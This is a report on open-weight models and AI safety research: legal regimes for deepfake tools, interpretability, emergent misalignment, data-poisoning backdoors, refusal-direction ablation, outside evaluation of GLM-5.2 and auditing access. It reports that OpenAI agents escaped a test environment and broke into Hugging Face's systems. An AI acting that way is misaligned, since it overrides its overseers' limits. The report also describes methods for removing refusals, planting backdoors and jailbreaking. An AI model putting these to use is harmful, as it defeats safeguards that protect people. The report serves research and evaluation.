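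In July, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) relayed the worry that a ban on apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face. But the law is worded more broadly and applies to AI systems, and a Space with a working interface looks very much like one. A bare LoRA file is a harder case, because the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A person who uploads only the file may therefore escape the ban.

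It is also unclear who would be legally responsible for a Space. The law is aimed first at the provider, usually whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name. On Hugging Face this is often an anonymous hobbyist, and much of the Act applies only to commercial or professional activity. Hugging Face is a company and runs the Space on its own machines, but it did not write the tool. The ban is only days old, and no court has decided whether running someone else's tool is enough to make a company responsible. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not protect the hobbyist or Hugging Face, since it excludes prohibited uses.

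If Hugging Face were liable, it could be fined up to €35 million, more than a third of its yearly revenue, which Transformer reported in June was running at just over $100 million. The €35 million limit would apply because it is higher than the alternative, seven per cent of revenue, which is about $7 million.

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, gives Hugging Face clearer duties. A company that stores users' content must let anyone report illegal material and must explain why when it removes something. It is generally not liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of the content and doesn't act quickly. It has no general duty to check everything users upload. Platforms above a certain size must also warn, and then suspend, users who frequently post plainly illegal content.

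The two laws may therefore work best together. Until this month, Hugging Face could argue that a tool for making deepfakes was not itself illegal, even if the images were. If a Space is now a prohibited system, a victim can report it as illegal content, and the company risks liability for leaving it running. But somebody still has to find and report the Space.

The strictest tier of the Digital Services Act would remove some of that burden from victims. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create, take steps to reduce them and pay for outside audits. *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés* (Lellouche, 2026) reports that the Commission put ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under these rules on 31 August. Hugging Face is probably too small to qualify, with about 18 million users worldwide by Nvidia's count, although the threshold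 also counts visitors without accounts.

Early enforcement has focused on bigger distributors. When the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *UE : l'interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU a day later. One day is too short to judge a law, but regulators who still have these websites to pursue may take a while to reach individual Spaces.

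### The law in Britain and the United States

Outside the EU, the law has mostly dealt with sexual deepfakes themselves rather than the models that make them. Sharing these images is illegal in Britain and the United States, and since May 2026 the US Take It Down Act has required many online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. A hub may therefore have to delete a preview image from a model's page while the model that made it stays available. Transformer reported in June that Britain had passed a law against distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes but had not yet brought it into force, and that the United States had no explicit ban.

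A victim in the United States may therefore have a stronger legal claim over a single image than over the file that can generate thousands more. Hugging Face can act without new legislation from Congress, because its policy already prohibits the file.

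## Safety research that depends on open weights

People can stop an open-weight model from refusing requests because they can change anything in it. Scientists use the same freedom to find out why models misbehave, and many of them get their models from Hugging Face.

### What weights add to a chat service

A user of a closed model can send it text and read the reply. That is enough to learn whether the model gives dangerous advice, but rarely enough to learn why.

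As a model processes a token, each layer produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A researcher who has the weights can record the activations, change some of them partway through the calculation and see whether the answer changes. For example, if a pattern of activations appears whenever a model lies, removing the pattern is a good way to test whether it produces the lie or merely accompanies it.

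Open weights also let researchers train two copies of a model on datasets that differ in one respect and compare the results. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, but Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, point out that these services reveal little or nothing about how the training works. If a developer also publishes checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training, researchers can see when a behaviour first appeared.

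When an experiment uses open weights, other people can repeat it on the same weights. When a company retires a closed model, nobody outside it can rerun earlier work on that model. Even while the model is available, the company may add hidden instructions or filters, so an outsider can't be sure which part of the system produced a result. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that many conclusions rest on assumptions that researchers can justify only with information available for open-weight models.

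Researchers cannot repeat a model's original training from its weights alone, because they also need the training data and code. Miller and colleagues looked at eight families of open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Qwen, and found that none had public training data.

Nobody appears to have counted how many safety papers depend on open weights. The closest count is from Miller and colleagues, who reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of the eight model families in the title or abstract. They found that 258 needed the weights. About two-thirds of those fine-tuned a model, and 27% examined its internals. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and read the answers. But the sample isn't limited to safety research, and because of how the team selected it, 258 out of 550 is not the share of AI research that needs weights.

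*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that 44.0% of scientific papers that used a single family of language models in 2026 used open-weight models, so most used closed ones. The case for open weights therefore depends on the particular kinds of experiment that need them.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. They often share the models and the tools for studying them.

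EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the 16 Pythia models in 2023 so that others could study the training process. The models have 70 million to 12 billion weights, and EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints of each, along with the training text and the order in which it was used. In one experiment, the Pythia team resumed training from checkpoints about 93% of the way through, after changing masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining text. The retrained models showed less gender bias on standard tests. Because everything else stayed the same, the team could attribute the reduction to the pronouns. The OLMo models, also published with their data and checkpoints, let researchers do similar work on larger and more capable models.

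Other shared tools help researchers read activations. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, represents each token at each layer as 5,376 numbers. One number usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas, so looking at it directly explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates these numbers into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of which are zero at any moment. It approximates the activations, x, as a sum:

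x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of 5,376 numbers, each f is the strength of that pattern for the current token, and b is a constant. Training reduces the error in this sum while penalising the use of many features at once. Researchers then look for the text that activates each feature most strongly and name the feature.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced interpretability tools for every size of Gemma 3. One feature responds to phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam", and turning up another set of features makes the model talk like a pirate. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most users start with versions that have about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. Making the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, which few university groups could do themselves.

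Outsiders have used the tools to question whether they work as well as people hoped. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the first Gemma Scope with a simpler way of reading the model's own components and finds little difference in interpretability. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many features of transcoders, related tools that imitate one part of a model, closely match single units already in the model. By the time DeepMind released the second set of tools, its own team had given basic research on them a lower priority. It's unclear how much such tools will contribute to safety, but publishing them let people with no stake in them check how well they work.

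### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code.

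*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. So the model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

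The main model in that study was GPT-4o, which is closed. The team trained it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the discovery itself did not require open weights. But the service did not let them look inside the model for an explanation.

Within months, Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in open-weight models, some with only half a billion weights. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports instead of code, and published the misaligned models for others to study. Researchers call such models "model organisms", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

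Nadaf, who lists no institution, used these published models and the model they were built from, Qwen2.5-14B, to test one possible explanation, that the model already has an internal representation of a reckless speaker and that bad advice in one field activates it everywhere.

The first step was to find that representation in the untouched model. Nadaf had Qwen write answers and then ran each one back through the model twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as cautious. The words of the answer were identical, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports. The resulting patterns overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

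Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing the shared pattern from its activations at every step. This reduced the share of misaligned answers after training from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the reckless pattern to a model that had received no bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour, at least in this model. No ordinary chat or fine-tuning service would have allowed the experiment.

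This work did not yield a usable safeguard. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so a developer who did this during ordinary training might lose the skill they wanted to teach. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training to remove the misalignment, but it remained each time.

Nadaf also did not reproduce part of the original finding. Nadaf's models trained on code with unexplained flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the security-course version. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in the models trained on unexplained flaws. A more sensitive measurement of the first training step did detect the difference between the two kinds of data, so the smaller model may respond to intent too weakly for it to affect whole answers.

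Such experiments need little enough computing power that many groups can try them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that each misalignment run took 20 to 75 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies one procedure to eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets, and warns that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found signs that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If that result holds up, developers might get some warning before fine-tuning begins.

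### Hidden behaviour from harmless-looking data

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or other trigger appears. An attacker can create one by adding "poisoned" examples to a model's training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the poison's effect, rather than diluting it as one would expect.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The replies contained numbers and no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that ordinary Qwen had written for other users, the new model answered in German on 72.0% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none that didn't.

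The numbers seem to carry faint statistical traces of the model that generated them, and another copy of that model can learn from these traces. In the poisoned lists, the traces always appear with both the name Michael and the task of continuing a list. A model trained only on those lists can associate the German with the task, so the training has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the traces, which makes the name a better explanation for the German.

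Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the behaviour that a prompt with the trigger brings out:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the German to the task and to the name. With a at 50, c at 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness to the actual 72% proves little, but the formula does explain why the German disappeared when they replaced all the clean lists with unrelated data, in this case general instructions and answers.

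A second experiment tested a more serious behaviour, using poisoned examples in which an assistant cheated on the way a task was graded after being told to care only about passing. Some developers use such instructions deliberately, hoping the model will link the cheating to the instruction and behave well without it. Each training set had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth were poisoned and the rest were ordinary answers, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the misalignment rate stayed at about 4%, so a routine safety test would have missed the change.

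These results complicate the filtering of training data, because a dataset that looks harmless when tested alone may be harmful in a mixture. That matters on a hub, where people combine datasets from several publishers. The researchers suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing, but have not tested this.

The work also shows why control over training is useful. When the team switched to a simpler method of updating the weights, the model never learned to answer Michael in German. A customer of a commercial fine-tuning service usually cannot change this method, so could not have discovered that it mattered.

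### What the hub contributes

None of this research strictly needed a hub. Google could have put Gemma Scope on its own website, and Turner and colleagues could have sent their models to anyone who asked. Hosting on Hugging Face mainly reduces the work for other researchers and keeps the files in one place after the original team has moved on.

Open weights can save researchers with few resources a lot of work. Nadaf could start from a model that Alibaba had trained and three misaligned versions that another team had made and put on Hugging Face. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses eleven models from three companies and four sets of tools that other people had built. Hugging Face pages also contain practical advice. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* follows a recommendation on Gemma Scope's page about which of its many versions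 to use. But that paper's comparison had gaps because nobody had published transcoders for three of the models it covered.

Nobody has measured how much research happened only because of the hub. Researchers would probably have shared the famous models anyway. The hub may matter more for small files that only a few people want, since those are the most likely to disappear from a university server.

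Stricter moderation could affect this work. A model deliberately trained to give dangerous medical advice looks much the same whether its maker wants to study it or use it. A hub that automatically removed such models would also remove the evidence behind published results, so it would need a way to recognise research models, perhaps by putting them behind an access request form.

### Research that made refusals easier to remove

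An experiment that explains how a safeguard works can also help people defeat it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each model, refusal depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. When the researchers suppressed this pattern, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding the pattern made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

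The finding showed that refusals remained fragile after safety training in models from several developers, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release weights. It also gave people a simpler and cheaper way to remove refusals than the fine-tuning they had used before.

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a preview of the paper, the researchers argued that publication added no new risk. People could already undo safety training cheaply, and the developers of all the models in the study had also released versions without it. The researchers hoped the result would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage work on stronger safeguards.

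Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later had mixed feelings about that argument. He had assumed that anyone who really wanted an altered model would fine-tune one. He now thinks he was wrong about the demand, which was considerable once the job became easier and other people wrote good software and tutorials. By his count, about 5,000 models on Hugging Face used the nickname for an adapted version of the technique, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each. He still believes altered models would have been available without the paper and that it had a larger effect on research. The paper has more than 400 citations, and researchers at Meta have worked on a defence against the technique.

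Nanda is probably right that such models would have existed anyway. But the original argument was about whether people could remove refusals, and the number who do so depends heavily on how easy it is. The surge in altered models after someone released more convenient software in November 2025 supports this. A fair assessment would therefore count some of those models as a harm of the research, though nobody can say how many.

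Both the benefit and the harm required open weights. The researchers could not have done the experiment on a closed model, and customers of a closed model cannot use the result to edit the model.

### Whether findings on small models carry over

The most serious objection to this research is that its findings may not apply to more capable models. Clarke and colleagues used language models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, and Nadaf used one with 14 billion. The systems that worry people most are far more capable, and they might hide their behaviour better or fail in ways that small models cannot.

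Some evidence supports this worry, including the missing effect of intent in Nadaf's runs. Clarke and colleagues also mention earlier work in which GPT-4.1 took on a general 19th-century manner after training on obsolete bird names, while open-weight models did so much more weakly. Someone who tested only the open models could have dismissed an effect that was strong in a leading closed one. Tests on small models may therefore miss dangers in larger models, as well as suggest dangers that don't apply to them.

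Other results do hold across a wide range of models. Arditi and colleagues found the same kind of refusal pattern in models that differed forty-fold in size. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, notes that closed developers frequently adopt techniques that researchers developed on open-weight models. This suggests the developers find the techniques useful, though it doesn't show that any particular finding transfers to closed models.

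The best open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag applies only to hacking, but Casper and colleagues cite safety research on DeepSeek-R1 as independent work on a model near the frontier. However, few outsiders can afford to experiment on models as large as DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models in the review by Miller and colleagues had 7 billion to 70 billion weights. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports running each experiment five times on models of up to 20 billion weights but only once on 70-billion-weight models, because of the cost. So the gap between the models that academics study and the best closed models is much wider than the gap between the best open and closed models, and grants of computing time might narrow it more than further releases would.

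Outsiders also depend on what a few companies choose to publish. Dunivin found that high-quality Chinese models drove the recent growth in scientists' use of open weights, while use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. If Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen, researchers could keep the old versions, but over time these would become less like the models people use.

### Research inside companies and supervised access

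AI companies could run all of these experiments on their own models, including ones nobody else has seen. They have more computing power than universities, and Gemma Scope shows that they sometimes do work outsiders could not. Their staff may be the only people who can answer questions about the strongest models.

A company decides which of its results to publish and has reasons to withhold embarrassing ones. Outsiders who have the weights can check its claims and study questions that the company has no interest in. Even researchers with ties to a closed developer often choose open models. Clarke, for example, worked in an Anthropic fellowship programme but used open models from Alibaba and Google, so anyone who doubts the results can try to reproduce them.

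Supervised access is a more promising alternative. A company could keep its weights private and let approved researchers record activations or run their own training on its computers. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment through a limited version of this, OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Miller and colleagues accept that companies could offer much more, but note that companies have commercial reasons not to, because detailed access might expose their trade secrets.

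Such a scheme would have to let researchers publish without the company's permission and keep old models available for years, or nobody could repeat the work. Somebody would also have to decide who gets access, and an application process that favoured established institutions might have turned away Nadaf and Arditi, who both listed themselves as independent.

These conditions matter most for models that would be dangerous to release, because outside researchers usually can't study those models without supervised access. For a model with 8 billion parameters and no unusual capabilities, publishing the weights is simpler and lets many more people do the research. AISI has privileged access to some closed models but still uses open weights for part of its research on model transparency.

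## What outside evaluators can test

Evaluators usually have a more practical aim than scientists who study how models work. They want to know what a particular model can do, how easily people can misuse it and whether its developer has described it accurately. If the weights are public, they can find out without the developer's help. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example because it describes the tests in unusual detail.

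### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It sent no requests to Z.ai or to any company that hosts the model, so none of them could see the test questions, filter the answers or substitute another version.

The evaluators first had to check that they were running the model properly, since a wrong setting or a missing prompt can make a good model look poor. On CAISI's own mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had published on the model's Hugging Face page. The evaluators used 8 bits per weight instead of 16 because Z.ai seems to serve customers that way. They then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, in graduate-level science and competition mathematics, and reproduced the results.

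CAISI then compared GLM-5.2 with three closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on part of Chrome, with credit for partial progress) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
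| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing problems in public code) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, it scored 12 points below Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 19 points below, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 may have memorised some answers to the public test, but nobody outside CAISI can check the private one.

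Z.ai had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. Attackers hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. CAISI had GLM-5.2 work in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and tried the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None succeeded. CAISI then used a program that kept devising new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

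In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak (wording meant to trick a model into complying). But on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build an attack without mentioning a victim, it never refused in up to 300 turns. Someone who wanted its help with an attack could often get it just by leaving out the motive.

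Private companies were faster, and Axios reported nine days after the release that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, had already tested the model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives their figures. Semgrep had GLM-5.2 look for a common website flaw that lets users open other people's records. It scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, compared with 37% and 28% for two versions of Anthropic's coding agent and 53 to 61% for Semgrep's own system. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security puzzles, and Graphistry's product running Claude Opus solved 35. Both companies had a commercial reason to show that their tools improve on a model used alone, but anyone who doubts their results for GLM-5.2 can test the same weights.

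### When the developer controls access

CAISI had to access the Anthropic and OpenAI models through cloud services. To measure their full ability, it used versions with the outer safeguards switched off, which it could get only with the developers' cooperation. It used the settings that ordinary customers get for the safeguard tests.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them send requests to a model and read its replies. Developers grant this access at their own discretion, and rarely more than a few weeks before launch, according to the paper. Gray-box and white-box access reveal some or all of a model's internals. Auditors may also need material outside the model, such as training data and the company's own test results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making companies more secretive.

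A closed model can also change or disappear between tests. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, notes that a model can score differently at different times under the same name. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 to citizens and Anthropic suspended access to it, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Outside evaluators who were still testing it would have had to stop.

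Outside evaluators can get limited access even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, investigated. They say they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the investigators had seven agreed questions, could not send requests to the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that was not already public.

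The redactions probably did little damage, since the investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. The ban on using the model was a bigger problem, because the investigators couldn't put it in a similar situation to see whether it did the same thing. METR has since said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder.

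Public weights would meet only the first of those demands. NVIDIA's page for GLM-5.2, for example, lists the size, collection and labelling of the model's training data as "Undisclosed". Outsiders can run the model as often as they like but cannot check whether Z.ai trained it on the tests they are using.

### How much access auditors need

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. In a 2025 exercise that supported their argument, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send the model requests failed.

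Goyal and colleagues measured how the value of access to a model depends on the audit. They trained small networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many examples it had and how much of the model it could see. One task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. The auditor's score was the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing would score 50%.

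| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 examples, without internal activations | 90% |
| 100 examples, with activations from one layer | 92% |
| 3,000 examples, with activations from one layer | 98% |

A single layer provided nearly all the benefit, and each further layer added a point or less. But when the researchers tested fully equipped auditors on kinds of lie they had not trained on, their average score fell from 99% to 67%. The auditors may have learned to recognise when a model had been told to lie, rather than lying in general. More access sometimes made them worse on new kinds of lie.

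Access to the internals hardly helped with a second task, measuring whether a model's predictions differed between two groups of people. The auditor could measure this from the model's outputs and mainly needed more of them. A third task was to catch a developer who secretly returned the model's answer to a different question. An auditor that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many it collected. Access to the internals helped, though this experiment used tiny models with five inputs each.

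Auditors with the weights don't need a detector for that last kind of cheating, because they compute the answers themselves. But for simple measurements of a model's outputs, a generous allowance of requests to a closed model may be nearly as good as having the weights. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone does not make evaluators' results useful.

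### Permission to publish and protection from lawsuits

Several developers want outside evaluators to work inside their companies, which is called embedded evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. One idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work.

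Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that its established evaluators decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say when the cuts are large. Some protection for trade secrets is reasonable, but a detail that would help a rival may also show that a model is dangerous. If the company makes the final decision, readers cannot tell whether it cut a detail to protect a trade secret or to hide a danger.

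More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed stricter terms in AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Evaluators would have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. They would keep editorial control, and companies could make only temporary redactions, for listed reasons such as security. Payment could not depend on the findings, and evaluators would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. The letter also proposes broader access for independent researchers, since a few embedded teams cannot examine everything.

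People who test a closed model without an agreement with the company take a greater risk. Many safety tests involve trying to get around a model's safeguards, which the company's terms of service may forbid, so testers can lose their accounts or face legal threats. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. They repeated this proposal in 2025 as part of a wider plan for reporting flaws in AI systems. The September 2026 letter still called for legal protection, even for evaluators whom companies invite in.

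A tester can run GLM-5.2 without an account that could be suspended. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that Z.ai published the model under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use. Criminal law still applies. Making sexual images of children is illegal in many countries, even if the purpose is to test whether a model will do it.

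### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hubs also host public rankings of models. The best known was Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which started in 2023. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* says the leaderboard's makers had found published scores nearly impossible to reproduce. Developers often gave no code and chose prompts that suited their own model. The leaderboard asked every model the same questions in the same order, using one fixed version of a testing program from EleutherAI. Clémentine Fourrier, who leads Hugging Face's evaluation work, says it tested 11,000 models over two years.

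The ranking's popularity made it less informative. Some models had been trained on test questions or very similar material, especially for GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Some of this was accidental, because datasets that many people used for fine-tuning contained the questions. Some high-ranking models had gone through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning and merging, and a merged model could inherit contamination from any of its ancestors without its maker knowing.

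The tests also had faults. The scoring program stopped reading GSM8K answers at a colon, so it marked down models that wrote longer explanations. Several models that scored zero on GSM8K later did well on harder mathematics.

Hugging Face replaced all the tests in June 2024 and changed the way it averaged them. Under the new method, random guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100:

adjusted score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

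On a test with two choices per question, adjusting for chance turns a raw score of 52 into 4. Suppose one model scores 52 on that test and 0 on a written test, while another scores 40 and 10. The first has the higher raw average, 26 against 25. After the adjustment, which counts scores below chance as 0, the second has the higher average, 5 against 2.

Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. Its maintainers said it was becoming obsolete as models' abilities changed and might encourage developers to pursue irrelevant improvements. A post on the hub by burtenshaw recommended several community rankings instead, starting with Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

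Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, discusses a paper which found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality. If 27 equally good versions each had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The version of Llama 4 that Meta promoted on the Arena also differed from the weights it released. Because those weights were public, others could test them, and they ranked far lower.

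Hugging Face has since introduced Community Evals. Dominguez, in *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, describes it as a way for test datasets to host their own rankings and collect results from model pages. This can cover many more subjects than one central leaderboard. But the old leaderboard's main strength was that it reran the tests, which collecting scores does not do.

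Such rankings are of little use for judging safety unless their tests measure it. The six tests in the 2024 version covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, so a model with its refusals removed could rank as high as the original.

### Testing after release

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out, and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), when people had already had 31 days to download the model. A bad result could warn defenders and influence companies deciding whether to use the model, but no one could recall the weights.

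Developers could avoid much of this delay by giving evaluators the weights before everyone else. Z.ai waited two weeks after announcing GLM-5.3 to release its weights. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 took longer, but two weeks would be enough for some of the same tests.

The freedom to test also depends on money. According to Willison, GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes. Even at 8 bits per weight, it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, more than five of the H200 chips that CAISI used can hold. Outsiders can rent such machines, but a small group may have to use a hosting company's version, which brings back some of the uncertainty about what it is testing.

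Public weights do make testing less dependent on one institution. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre, now called CAISSI, had been asked to have its staff report informally to a White House office. Other evaluators can still repeat and extend its work on GLM-5.2, which they could not do for a closed model without its developer's permission.

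Outside evaluators could also test GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed. CAISI kept the refusals in place throughout and calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Removing them would probably change the ExploitBench score very little, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse those tasks. It could matter much more for biology, where the model declined some questions. Further training might also add skills. To estimate what criminals could do with the weights, evaluators would have to alter the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it.

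## Documentation, licences and release customs

Few people who download a model can test it as thoroughly as CAISI did. Most rely on what the publisher has written on the model's page, so a hub could do a lot for safety by making careful documentation and release normal. Nearly every popular model on Hugging Face now has a model card, and most have a licence. But a publisher can fill in a model card without assessing any risks, and publishers who are used to sharing models openly don't necessarily release them carefully.

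### Where model cards came from

Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and several colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. A card would have nine sections, including ones on the model's intended use, training data and ethical problems, and would report test results separately for different groups of people. If a face-recognition program makes mistakes with 2% of men and 10% of women, reporting only the 6% average would hide the difference.

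*A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the proposal's two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that detects toxic comments. Each program had a single job, so its developer could list most of the ways it might fail in a page or two. That is much harder for a general language model, because it has thousands of uses and strangers will alter it.

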